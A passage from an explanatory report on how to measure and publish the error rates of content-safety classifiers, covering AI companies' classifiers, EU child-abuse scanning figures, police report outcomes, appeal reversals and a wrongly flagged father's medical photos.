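Anthropic has published traffic figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which stop Claude from helping with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that the first generation raised Claude's refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's announcement of the system, this figure came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Claude also refuses some requests without any classifier, so the 0.38 points is the difference between two refusal rates and corresponds to 19 conversations.

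The classifiers may have added refusals even though the increase was not statistically significant. The announcement's error bars treat each refusal rate as a separate proportion. If the two rates came from separate samples of 5,000 conversations, and Claude alone refused 1%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from just below zero to about 0.8 percentage points. But if both versions handled the same 5,000 conversations and the classifiers could only add refusals, then the classifiers added all 19 extra refusals, and the exact 95% interval is 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points, which excludes zero.

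For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues ran a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The linear probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries. For every ten million queries, that is about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 flags, so more than 99% of the escalated queries ended without a flag. The false-positive rate for that month can't have been much above 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, but it is unknown how many of the flags were correct.

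The earlier result of 0.38% is an increase in refusals, estimated from 5,000 conversations, while the 2026 paper's 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged in a month. The 2026 paper nonetheless describes the earlier result as "a refusal rate of 0.38%" and calls its own figure substantially lower. A table in the same paper allows a fairer comparison because it gives the share of production queries that each of four systems refused.

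| System | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads requests and responses together | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version of that classifier | 0.036% |
| Final system with linear probe | 0.050% |

By this measure, the final system flags about a third less often than the previous generation, not seven or eight times less often. It flags 30% to 40% more often than the two intermediate systems, but it is much cheaper to run and testers found fewer serious ways around it.

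The researchers had set the thresholds of the first two systems in the table so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's traffic. Flag rates can therefore differ by a factor of two or more between populations, even when both consist of ordinary conversations.

Neither the 0.38-point increase nor the 0.05% flag rate is broken down by score, so a flag just above the threshold counts the same as one with the highest possible score. If 2% of the second system's flags were in a top score band, the false-positive rate for that band would be at most 1 in 100,000. If half of them were, the limit would be 1 in 4,000. Anthropic could calculate the actual limit from its shadow deployment's scores, without labeling anything.

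### Sampling flags by score band

A simple random sample of flags contains few of the highest-scoring ones, which matter most. In the ten-million example, the classifier flags 10,090 conversations at a threshold of 0.5, and a random sample of 650 flags would include only about ten from the top score band. The operator can instead sort the flags into score bands, draw a chosen number at random from each, and weight each reviewed case by the number of flags it represents.

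| Score | Flags | Reviewed | Weight | Found harmful | Estimated harmful flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and above | 150 | 150 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 up to 0.99 | 9,940 | 500 | 19.88 | 2 | 40 |

The estimated precision over all flags is 90 ÷ 10,090, or 0.9%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 52 ÷ 650, or 8%.

Reviewers read every flag in the top band, so its 33% precision has no sampling error for this period. It does have sampling error as a forecast for similar traffic. Of the 150 flags, 100 were wrong, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 58% to 74% for the share of wrong flags. In the lower band, reviewers found two harmful cases in a sample of 500. The interval for the harmful share is 0.05% to 1.4%, or between 5 and 143 harmful flags across the band. Overall precision is therefore between 0.5% and 1.9%.

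Pinterest's system for measuring rule-breaking content uses the same idea without fixed bands. According to Dobi and colleagues, each item's chance of entering the daily sample is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score. They add a small constant to the score so that no item has a zero chance. If every conversation counts equally, $p_i$ is the probability of drawing conversation $i$, $a_i = 1/p_i$ is its weight, and $Y_i$ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, their estimate of the harmful share and its standard error become

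$$\hat b = \frac{\sum_i a_i Y_i}{\sum_i a_i}, \qquad SE \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,(Y_i-\hat b)^2}}{\sum_i a_i}$$

The 95% interval is $\hat b \pm 1.96\,SE$. Like the bootstrap interval, it has zero width if reviewers find no errors in a band, so such a band needs the exact bound.

The risk score only affects which items are sampled and is never used as a label. In three policy areas, weighting by score raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by factors of 6 to 11. The estimate stays correct on average even if the scores get worse. In a simulation with badly degraded scores, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, but the interval became 63% wider because the sample contained fewer violations.

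Favoring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 labels in the same simulation, weighting the sample by the score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with weighting by views alone. When the sample was weighted by the fourth power of the score, violations made up a fifth of it, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. This happened because a few low-scoring items had such large weights in the estimate that they dominated it.

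Estimates of recall have this problem even with equal weights. In the ten-million example, the true recall is 90%, and about 9.99 million conversations are unflagged, ten of them harmful. In a random sample of 10,000 of these, each conversation represents 999 unflagged conversations. About 99% of such samples contain no harmful conversation and give a recall estimate of 100%. Nearly all the rest contain one and give an estimate of 8%.

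### Labeling errors

The labels can come from human reviewers or from a language model, and either one is itself a classifier with a recall and a false-positive rate. With $r_L$ and $f_L$ for the labeler's rates, the measured share of harmful cases is on average

$$b_{\text{measured}} = b\,r_L + (1-b)\,f_L$$

When violations are rare, the second term can be as large as the first. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeler has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the labeler catches every violation, the measured share is about 0.2%, twice the true share, and half of the apparent violations are mistakes. The measured share falls to 0.19% if the labeler misses a tenth of the violations and to 0.15% if it misses half, which is still too high. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues tune their labeling prompts mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping recall above a minimum.

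The distortion grows as the base rate falls. At 1 in 100,000, the same labeler would overstate the harmful share about a hundredfold. In the ten-million example, it would label about 10,000 unflagged conversations as harmful, although only ten are.

If the labeler's error rates are known, the Rogan-Gladen formula, first developed for medical screening, removes the bias:

$$b = \frac{b_{\text{measured}} - f_L}{r_L - f_L}$$

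With $r_L$ = 90% and $f_L$ = 0.1%, a measured share of 0.19% corrects to the true share of 0.1%. But if $f_L$ is known only to lie between 0.05% and 0.15%, the corrected share could be anywhere from 0.16% down to 0.04%. Narrowing $f_L$ even to that range takes about 15,000 harmless items with trustworthy labels. Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected figure, but switch to the corrected one when the labeler's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when its disagreement with human reviewers could be mistaken for a real trend. They also check the labeler on items from the same weighted sample, because risky or widely seen content may be harder to judge than the items in a convenient test set.

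In a band where most flags are right, it matters both when reviewers reject correct flags and when they confirm false ones. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 flags and err on 2% of them. If every flag is right, they will call about 20 of them wrong. Confirming false flags is more dangerous. If 20 of the 1,000 flags are false and reviewers confirm all 1,000, they will report no errors, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of 0.3% when the true share of wrong flags is 2%.

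Reviewing more flags doesn't help, because the 2% of cases that reviewers get wrong could all be false flags. A safe upper bound has to add the reviewers' error rate to the statistical bound, which gives 2.3% here. Correcting for the reviewers' errors works only if their error rate is known very precisely. If they judge 25 of 1,000 flags to be false and mislabel 2% of both harmful and harmless cases, the corrected share of false flags is 0.5%. That share rises to 1.0% if they mislabel 1.5% of the harmful cases instead, and falls to zero if they mislabel 2.5%.

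A 2% error rate for reviewers is not pessimistic. Pinterest keeps its reviewers' absolute error rates confidential, but Dobi and colleagues report how much other labelers' error rates differ from a single trained reviewer's, with experts' labels as the reference. In one policy area, a vote of three language models had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than the reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. In another, a language model's miss rate was 8.2 points lower, so the reviewer missed at least 8.2% of violations. The expert-labeled sets may be harder than an average day's content, but top-band false flags are probably hard cases too. Experts found that the language model's false positives were mostly borderline material.

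### Blind double review

In blind double review, two people label each case without seeing each other's verdict, and an expert settles disagreements. If each reviewer independently errs on 2% of cases, both make the same mistake on only 0.04%, or one case in 2,500. That could support a much smaller upper limit on the share of wrong flags. But double review doesn't catch errors that the two reviewers share, for the same reason that two classifiers can wrongly flag the same conversation.

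The disagreement rate can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. Suppose two reviewers each err on 2% of cases and share half of those errors. They will disagree on 2% of cases. An analyst who assumes their errors are independent will conclude that each errs on about 1% of cases and that both err on 0.01%. In fact, both err on 1%, which is a hundred times higher.

Pinterest's figures suggest that reviewers share errors. A majority vote of three people had a false-positive rate 1.9 points lower than a single reviewer's. If the single reviewer's rate was 2.7%, the lowest value compatible with the other results, the vote's rate was 0.8%. It would have been 0.2% if the three reviewers' errors were independent. A higher single-reviewer rate would make the gap between the vote's actual rate and the rate expected under independence larger.

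To find shared errors, an operator can mix in cases that experts have already labeled carefully. These should include the kind of harmless conversation that the classifier wrongly flags, such as violent fiction, since an easy conversation about cooking would test very little.

Reviewers who can see a high score may also tend to confirm it, which psychologists call automation bias. Suppose reviewers of the 150 top-band flags recognize all 50 harmful conversations but also accept 40 of the 100 harmless ones because of their high scores. They confirm 90 flags, and precision appears to be 60% instead of 33%. A second reviewer who sees the score is subject to the same bias, so double review is blind only if the score is hidden as well.

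Reviewers who know that their queue contains only high-scoring flags can guess the score even when it is hidden. Adding unflagged conversations to the queue makes the score harder to infer. In Pinterest's system, the labeling model's listed inputs are the content, the policy and a prompt, and don't include the risk score. An operator can also measure how much the score biases reviewers by showing it to them for a random half of the cases and comparing how often they confirm the flag in each half.

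### OpenAI's estimates of rare conversations

Along with its October 2025 estimates for psychosis or mania (0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the numbers significantly, and that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improved. It also said it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

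These figures estimate how common the signs are, not how often the system is wrong about them. Under the label-error formula, a detector that wrongly marked 0.07% of unaffected users each week would produce the psychosis estimate even if no user had symptoms. If it wrongly marked 0.035%, about half of the users counted in that estimate would be mistakes. OpenAI did not give a precision or a false-positive rate with the estimates, so readers can't tell how many of the 70,000 users per 100 million were correctly identified.

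The effect of errors also depends on whether users or messages are counted. If errors are independent and occur in 1 in 100,000 messages, a user who sends 70 messages a week has a 0.07% chance of at least one false flag that week. If that user were typical, errors could account for the whole user estimate but only a tenth of the message estimate. OpenAI hasn't described its errors in enough detail to show whether anything like this happened.

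The estimates are still useful as rough base rates. At those rates, for half of a detector's flags to be correct, its recall would have to be about 10,000 times its false-positive rate for messages and about 1,400 times for users.

Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If each response had a correct rating and clinicians erred independently and equally often in both directions, each clinician would be wrong on 13% to 18% of responses. Because they were judging how well the model answered, this doesn't give the error rate of a reviewer who checks flags for whether a user is unwell. It is still a reason to measure that rate instead of assuming that experts are nearly always right.

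OpenAI also published test results for the model's answers. On one set of mental-health conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% between the August and October versions of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent average traffic. The tests also don't measure flagging errors, because a model can answer well whether or not a classifier has flagged the user.

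### Figures in system cards and risk reports

AI companies' 2026 safety documents describe false positives mostly in relative terms. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the model's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. The card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is "not intended to block", so a harmless virology question isn't a false positive if the classifier is meant to block virology. The ordinary false-positive rate, which counts every harmless case the classifier flags, could be much higher.

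Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model answered it. In August 2026, a retrained classifier reduced these biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An 85% reduction could mean a fall from 2% of requests to 0.3%, or from 0.02% to 0.003%. In Anthropic's *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations*, the education company reports a threefold reduction in the false-positive rate for signs of self-harm and distress among the 8 to 10 million student messages it checks each month, but no absolute rate. Teachers still get about 9,000 false alarms a month if the old rate was 0.3%, or about 90 if it was 0.003%.

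Tech Jack Solutions reports Anthropic's early estimate that Fable 5's classifier triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. An outside test by seconds0 found that it blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, or 36%. Both figures can be true because the test included many questions about biology and medicine. The classifier blocked every high-school biology question and 73% of virology questions, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Errors concentrated in a few subjects have little effect on an average over all sessions.

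According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, its biology classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on traffic from contractors who rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so the system recorded no flags and the logged flag rate would have been zero.

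Anthropic later used a language model as a classifier to search the transcripts it had kept. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this search flagged 62 transcripts that were not part of authorized safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. If all 62 flags were wrong and nearly all the exchanges had been kept, the false-positive rate would be under one in a million and precision on this traffic would be zero. Both conditions are uncertain, because a transcript can contain material that the classifier is right to flag even if the person meant no harm, and the number of transcripts searched may have been much smaller than 133 million.

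The same report describes how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. A second stage filters out apparent false positives, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining records a week. Their verdicts can show how often the remaining alerts are right, but measuring how many real problems the filter removes would require a sample of the records it discarded. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that, for chemical and biological misuse, the company has given less priority to offline monitoring, in which slower classifiers examine traffic afterwards, because the results weren't "actionable enough". Offline classifiers could still help validate the real-time ones because they can spend more time and computing power on each case.

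### When the traffic changes

A validated error rate applies to the traffic, classifier and written policy in place when the operator measured it. Anthropic's shadow deployment ran through the end-of-year holidays, when people probably ask fewer chemistry homework questions than in May. The exam-question test of Fable 5 went out of date when Anthropic retrained the classifier in August, and seconds0 had warned that the test's results were only a snapshot.

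Such changes are easy to miss because a classifier that has become less accurate produces no error message. Leong tested a monitor that stores a reference set of 100 or 200 scores and compares it with the same number of recent scores using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest difference, across all score levels, between the shares of the two sets that fall at or below that level. The monitor raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit chosen from streams without change.

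Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of change. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With windows of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average. But most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the monitor was detecting a large, deliberate change in the scores, which Leong notes is different from detecting a loss of accuracy. On mixed traffic resembling real use, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless the limit was recalibrated on similar traffic.

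This kind of monitor isn't sensitive enough to detect a rise in false positives in a top score band. If the false-positive rate there rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the distribution of all scores would change by less than 0.01 percentage points. With 100 scores in each set, a difference has to reach about 19 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting the increase would take over 400 million scores in each set.

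Counting top-band flags is far more sensitive. In the running example, a million conversations normally produce about 15 of them, and a tenfold rise in the false-positive rate would increase that to about 105. The count doesn't show whether the extra flags are errors or a real increase in harm, so reviewers still have to read a sample. The count can also stay level while precision falls. If true flags dropped from 50 to 10 per ten million conversations and false flags rose from 100 to 140, the total would remain 150, but precision would fall from 33% to 7%. An operator therefore needs to review some top-band flags regularly, even when the flag rate is steady.

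An apparent change may also come from the labeler. False positives push measurements of rare content upwards, so Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise as suspect. They relabel the same sampled items and send those with the most influence on the estimate to experts. If the labeler caused the rise, they remeasure its error rates and correct the figures for the affected days. An operator can do the same for a top score band by having reviewers relabel some of last quarter's flags, mixed in unmarked with the new ones. If the old flags now get different labels, the reviewers' standards have changed, and the new error rate can't be compared directly with the old one.

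## Error figures from police, regulators and appeals

After a company acts on a flag, the user may appeal, a police officer may read the report, and a prosecutor may decide whether to bring charges. Decisions by people outside the company's review team can expose errors that the classifier and the reviewers share. Most published figures concern child sexual abuse material, because US companies report it to a clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards the reports to police forces in other countries.

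### Error ratios under the EU's temporary scanning rules

EU privacy law normally forbids companies to scan private messages without their users' consent. Regulation 2021/1232 made a temporary exception for messaging and webmail services that look for child sexual abuse, and it requires them to report their error figures every year. The exception lapsed on April 3, 2026. Some large companies kept scanning on other legal grounds, and German police still received more than 500 reports a day (Meister, 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*). On July 23, the EU approved a new version that lasts until April 3, 2028 (Bicer, 2026, *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection*) and excludes end-to-end encrypted messaging services (The Brussels Times, *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*).

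The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) includes data that five companies supplied for 2023 and 2024.

| Company | Error ratio 2023 | Error ratio 2024 | How the company calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flags that reviewers didn't confirm ÷ automatic flags |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action ÷ automatic flags |
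| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored ÷ items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account actions reversed ÷ appeals |
| Microsoft | None | None | Said it had too little data |

Only Google and Yubo, a social app, estimated the share of flags that are wrong. Google's figures are for hash matching, which looks for copies of known abuse images. Yubo's are for software that looks for new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. New images and grooming are harder to recognize than copies, so Google's 0.54% and Yubo's 13% aren't directly comparable. Google's drop from 18 errors to 10 could be chance, especially if several errors came from one wrong entry in the database of known images.

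Meta's ratio counts only the errors that led Meta to restore something. In 2023 Yubo suspended 7,720 EU accounts and restored about 50 after appeals, so Meta's method would give Yubo an error ratio of about 0.65% instead of 20%. The two methods also cover different stages, because moderators discard many wrong flags before anyone has a reason to appeal.

LinkedIn's 0% is zero divided by zero, so it isn't evidence of anything. LinkedIn processed over 24 million images from the EU in 2023 and identified two as abuse material. If its software flagged no others, its false-positive rate was below 1 in 12 million, even if both flags were wrong. Two correct flags would still be weak evidence of precision, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of wrong flags would be 78%.

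Microsoft could have published a similar limit. It processed 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000. Its false-positive rate can't have been higher than that unless reviewers had already removed false flags from the count.

The Commission acknowledges that the companies' figures may not be comparable. None of the five used the standard reporting form, which they said became available too late. None gave separate error rates for its different technologies. The Commission describes the ratios as measuring the technology without human review, but Meta's figure doesn't fit that description because it is based on items restored on appeal, and a human may have reviewed some of those before Meta acted.

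### How the Commission's report mixes up denominators

The European Commission wrongly infers a false positive rate from precision when it writes that a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organization, can be set to a precision of 99%, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". A precision of 99% means that 1% of flags are wrong. By Bayes' rule, both numbers can be right only if at least 9% of the scanned images are abuse material.

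In its 2024 data, Microsoft identified roughly 26,000 of the 9.6 billion items it processed as abuse material, or 0.00027%. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have falsely flagged 9.6 million items. Even if it had also found all the items Microsoft identified, its precision would have been about 0.3%. Thorn's classifier may have a much lower false-positive rate, but that rate can't be calculated from its precision alone.

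The Commission also cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash function, has a false-positive rate of no more than 1 in 50 billion, without saying whether this is per image or per comparison between two images. If it is per comparison, an image checked against a million known hashes has up to a 1 in 50,000 chance of a false match. The estimate can't cover mistakes in the database. If someone wrongly added a harmless photo to the list of known abuse images, PhotoDNA would correctly match copies of that photo, but all of those flags would be wrong.

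More than 800 scientists told the European Parliament in an open letter that current systems produce high rates of false positives at the scale of hundreds of millions of users, according to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026). The Commission, however, concludes that human reviewers overwhelmingly confirm automatic flags. Its figures for hash matching at Google support that conclusion. For new images and grooming, the only error ratios in its report are Yubo's 20% and 13%, and neither measures how many innocent users a scan of all private messages would flag.

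### Why a police report may lead nowhere

Police figures usually count the reports that officers could use. A report can be unusable for several reasons, only some of which are classifier errors.

| Outcome | Example | Was the classifier wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The content isn't what the classifier reported | A holiday photo that matched an abuse image | Yes |
| The content is as described but not criminal | A picture that breaks a platform's rules but not national law | Only if its task was to detect crimes |
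| The police can't pursue the report | An abuse image from an account that nobody can trace | No |

Suppose police receive 1,000 reports. In 20 the classifier was wrong, in 430 the content was as described but legal, in 400 the content was criminal but the police couldn't trace the sender, and 150 led to a case. Someone could describe 2%, 45% or 85% of the reports as "false", depending on which outcomes they counted.

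In Germany, the federal police (BKA) received 205,728 NCMEC reports in 2024 and found 106,353 of them, or 52%, criminally relevant under German law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint press release with the interior ministry and the federal commissioner against child sexual abuse. Meister found that about half were still irrelevant in 2026 and calls that half "false reports", as does a member of parliament quoted in the article. The data don't support that label, because the BKA's category depends on German law and the figures don't separate legal content from classifier mistakes. Some reports may also start with a user complaint instead of a classifier. Anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the 99,375 irrelevant reports in 2024 could have been classifier errors.

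Google's reviewers can reject only 0.54% of flags while German police find 48% of reports irrelevant because the reviewers apply the company's definition of abuse material, the police apply German criminal law, and the two groups see different mixtures of cases. The BKA's release for the following year, *Keine Entwarnung*, gives more than 100,000 relevant reports in 2025 but no total, so readers can't calculate the share.

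Many relevant reports also don't become separate cases. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the BKA forwarded about 16,000 cases from the 2024 total to state authorities. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, said that 75% of leads identify a suspect and that he expected 95% if internet providers had to keep IP address records for three months. By his estimate, a fifth of leads fail because the records are gone, which has nothing to do with the classifier. It isn't clear how the 75% relates to the 16,000 forwarded cases, since 75% of the relevant reports would be about 80,000. The BKA may combine several reports about one person into a single case, or Münch may have counted a different set of leads.

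Even a correct flag that reaches a prosecutor may not lead to a conviction. The German government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025), gives two examples of illegal possession in which prosecutors can drop the case. In one, a phone automatically downloads an abuse image from a group chat. In the other, parents find such material on their child's phone and forward it to a school to warn the staff. Flagging the material in either case would be a true positive for a classifier that detects abuse images, but it might be a false positive for one meant to find offenders.

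According to the same answer, Germany's court and prosecution statistics don't break down closed cases by offense. In *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, Rupp, Jünger and other AfD members (2026) asked the government in September 2026 how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. Those numbers would help distinguish more of the outcomes, but the classifier's errors would still have to be counted separately.

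### Police counts in other countries

In 2022, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published police figures on the 4,192 reports that Ireland received from NCMEC in 2020. Police confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. The other 2,869 (68%) were in neither group. Precision would be 89% if all of those were correct flags that didn't meet the legal definition, and 20% if all were mistakes.

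Later Irish data are less detailed. The European Commission lists 13,334 reports to Ireland in 2024, alongside 72 charges and summonses. The ratio of these numbers, 0.5%, doesn't measure the reports' precision, because a charge may come years after the report and the Irish data don't show which charges came from NCMEC reports.

Danish police opened cases equal to 33% of reports in 2022 and 19% in 2024. Reports rose by 44% over that period, while cases fell slightly. The classifiers might have become less precise, but the police might also have reached the limit of the cases they could handle. Swedish police opened unusually many investigations in 2023 because they worked through a backlog of low-priority reports going back to 2018, so the usable share changed without any change in the classifiers.

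Some countries count reports in ways that make the usable share look much higher. Latvia's total of 30 reports in 2024 leaves out those that didn't lead to criminal proceedings, while NCMEC counts 6,618 reports about Latvia for that year. Using Latvia's total as the denominator would make nearly every report appear usable.

Convictions are an even worse substitute for labels. Sweden, one of two countries that confirmed counting only convictions based on NCMEC reports, received 23,834 reports in 2024 and had 14 such convictions. If a conviction were the only proof that a report was right, 99.9% of Swedish reports would count as wrong. But several reports can concern one user, and cases from 2024 may not reach a final judgment until much later.

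### What platforms must publish under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, applies to every kind of content moderation. Article 15 requires all but small companies to publish, at least once a year, indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must do so twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed.

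The language breakdown can expose a cluster of errors that an overall average would hide. But the Act defines neither "accuracy" nor "error rate", so companies can calculate them in ways as different as those in the Commission's table. It also doesn't require a separate figure for the highest scores, so a platform can comply by reporting a pooled error rate that barely reflects its most serious actions.

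### Reversals on appeal

A company that divides reversals by all its actions will usually underestimate its errors. Let $e$ be the share of actions that are wrong, $a$ the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and $d$ the share of those appeals that succeed. If the company never reverses a correct decision,

$$\frac{\text{reversals}}{\text{actions}} = e \times a \times d$$

If a tenth of wrongly treated users appeal and half of those appeals succeed, the company sees only a twentieth of its errors. Meta's ratio of 0.32% for 2023 would then mean that 6.4% of its actions were wrong, and the 0.12% for 2024 would mean 2.4%. These values of $a$ and $d$ are invented for illustration, and Meta's data don't show the real ones.

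The most recent appeal figures in the European Commission's report are for 2024.

| Company and year | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | 254,500 | 11,600 | 4.6% |
| Meta, 2024 | 76,900 | 1,800 | 2.3% |
| Google, 2023 | 297 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Google, 2024 | 216 | 19 | 8.8% |
| Yubo, 2023 | 1,159 | about 50 | 4.3% |
| Yubo, 2024 | 31 | 0 | 0% |

Users appealed about 5% of Meta's actions in 2024. If the other 95% had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, Meta would have made about 35,000 errors instead of the 1,800 it counted. This extrapolation isn't a reliable estimate, because people who appeal aren't a random sample. Someone who knows that a photo was harmless has more reason to appeal than someone who shared abuse material, which would make 35,000 too high. But the figure could also be too low, because innocent people may not know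 how to appeal or may not want to draw attention to the accusation, and reviewers may wrongly reject valid appeals.

When the hardest cases are the ones appealed, the success rate of appeals is a poor guide to the error rate among the rest. Suppose 200 of 10,000 actions are wrong. If 150 of the wrongly treated users appeal, along with 350 users who were treated correctly, and the reviewers judge every appeal correctly, 30% of appeals succeed although only 2% of all actions were wrong. If those 350 users stopped appealing, the success rate would rise to 100% with no change in the classifier.

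Trends can mislead in the same way. User complaints to Yubo fell by 97% between 2023 and 2024, but the number of cases it identified fell by only 42%. A change in how Yubo collects or counts complaints seems a likelier reason than such a large rise in user satisfaction. Yubo's error ratio, measured by reversals, fell from 0.65% to zero, while the share of flags on which moderators took no action fell only from 20% to 13%.

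At Google, the share of hash matches that reviewers rejected halved, while the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.4% to 8.8%. Both changes rest on small counts. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the appeals concern account suspensions, some of which may have had nothing to do with hash matching. To find out how many unappealed actions were wrong, a company would have to have someone review a random sample of them afresh.

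### A father's medical photographs

*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal* (2022), by Kashmir Hill of the New York Times, describes how a false positive affected one family. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom Hill calls Mark, photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google's cloud storage, where the company's software flagged them. Two days later, Google disabled his account. He lost the email, contacts, family photos and phone number he had with Google.

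Mark appealed and explained the medical reason, but Google refused to restore the account. The San Francisco police investigated him and obtained the contents of his account with a search warrant. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still didn't restore the account and told Hill that it stood by its decision.

The flag was a false positive if the classifier was supposed to detect abuse, because the correct label was then "harmless". If it was supposed to detect any image of a naked child, the flag was correct, and a company using that definition could leave the case out of its error rate.

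The case shows that a harmless image can go through automatic detection, human review and an appeal without anyone correcting the mistake. This is evidence against multiplying the error rates of those checks as if they were independent. A reviewer who saw only the photos would not have known that a nurse had requested them, and neither did the software. Mark explained this in his appeal, but Google kept its decision.

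One case can't establish how often Google wrongly disables accounts. Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had lost his Google account in the same month after photographing his son for a doctor. Google disabled about 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, so two known errors mean that at least 1 in 135,000 were disabled wrongly. The true share could be thousands of times higher, because most people who lose an account this way don't speak to a reporter. Both errors involved medical photographs, so they are better evidence that Google's system is prone to misjudging those than that it is often wrong about other images.

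### Police referrals by AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how many users they refer to the police, but these counts don't measure how many referrals were wrong. OpenAI's count of just over 200 for the third quarter of 2026 is consistent with every referral being right or with most being wrong.

The count is small enough that OpenAI could practically follow up each referral. If the police told OpenAI the outcome of 200 referrals and none was wrong, the upper confidence bound on the share of wrong referrals would be 1.5%, assuming independent errors. If the police could resolve only 150 of them, the other 50 might all be wrong. OpenAI couldn't then rule out an error share of 25% or more without knowing why those cases had stayed open.

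Threats of violence are also harder to label than abuse images. If police visit someone a chatbot company referred and no attack follows, the referral may have prevented one, or the person may never have intended one. An officer could still check whether the conversation was fiction, a joke or a real plan. That judgment would be a much better label than whether an attack took place. The company would need to receive it in a form that staff can match to the original score.

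## What a validation report should state

A count of police referrals doesn't show how many were wrong, and most published figures for safety classifiers have similar gaps. A reader needs ten pieces of information to judge a claim about a top score band.

1. The action that a score in the band triggers. A share of wrong flags that is tolerable for a blocked reply may be unacceptable for a closed account. If the operator acts only after a second check, the report should give the error rate both before and after that check, measured rather than multiplied.
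2. The unit counted, which should match the action. An operator that suspends accounts should say how many harmless accounts it flagged, as well as how many harmless conversations.
3. The threshold, when the operator fixed it, and which cases it used to choose it. If those cases also supply the error count, the operator has partly chosen its own result.
4. Exact counts of false flags, all flags in the band, reviewed flags and harmless cases. Rounded percentages lose too much. For ten million conversations, "0.0%" could mean no false flags or nearly 5,000.
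5. The number of independent clusters, and what defines them. Xiao does this for DonkeyRail, the classifier for email agents. At its default threshold, it flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies (36%), and those replies came from 24 templates. Resampling whole templates gives a 95% interval of 22% to 52%, more than twice as wide as if the replies were independent.
6. An upper confidence bound calculated twice, once for independent errors and once allowing for clusters. The report should name both methods and say whether the bounds are one-sided.
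7. The source of the harmless cases. Ordinary traffic, near misses and prompts written by testers can give very different rates for the same classifier. Readers also need to know which languages, products or customers the operator left out.
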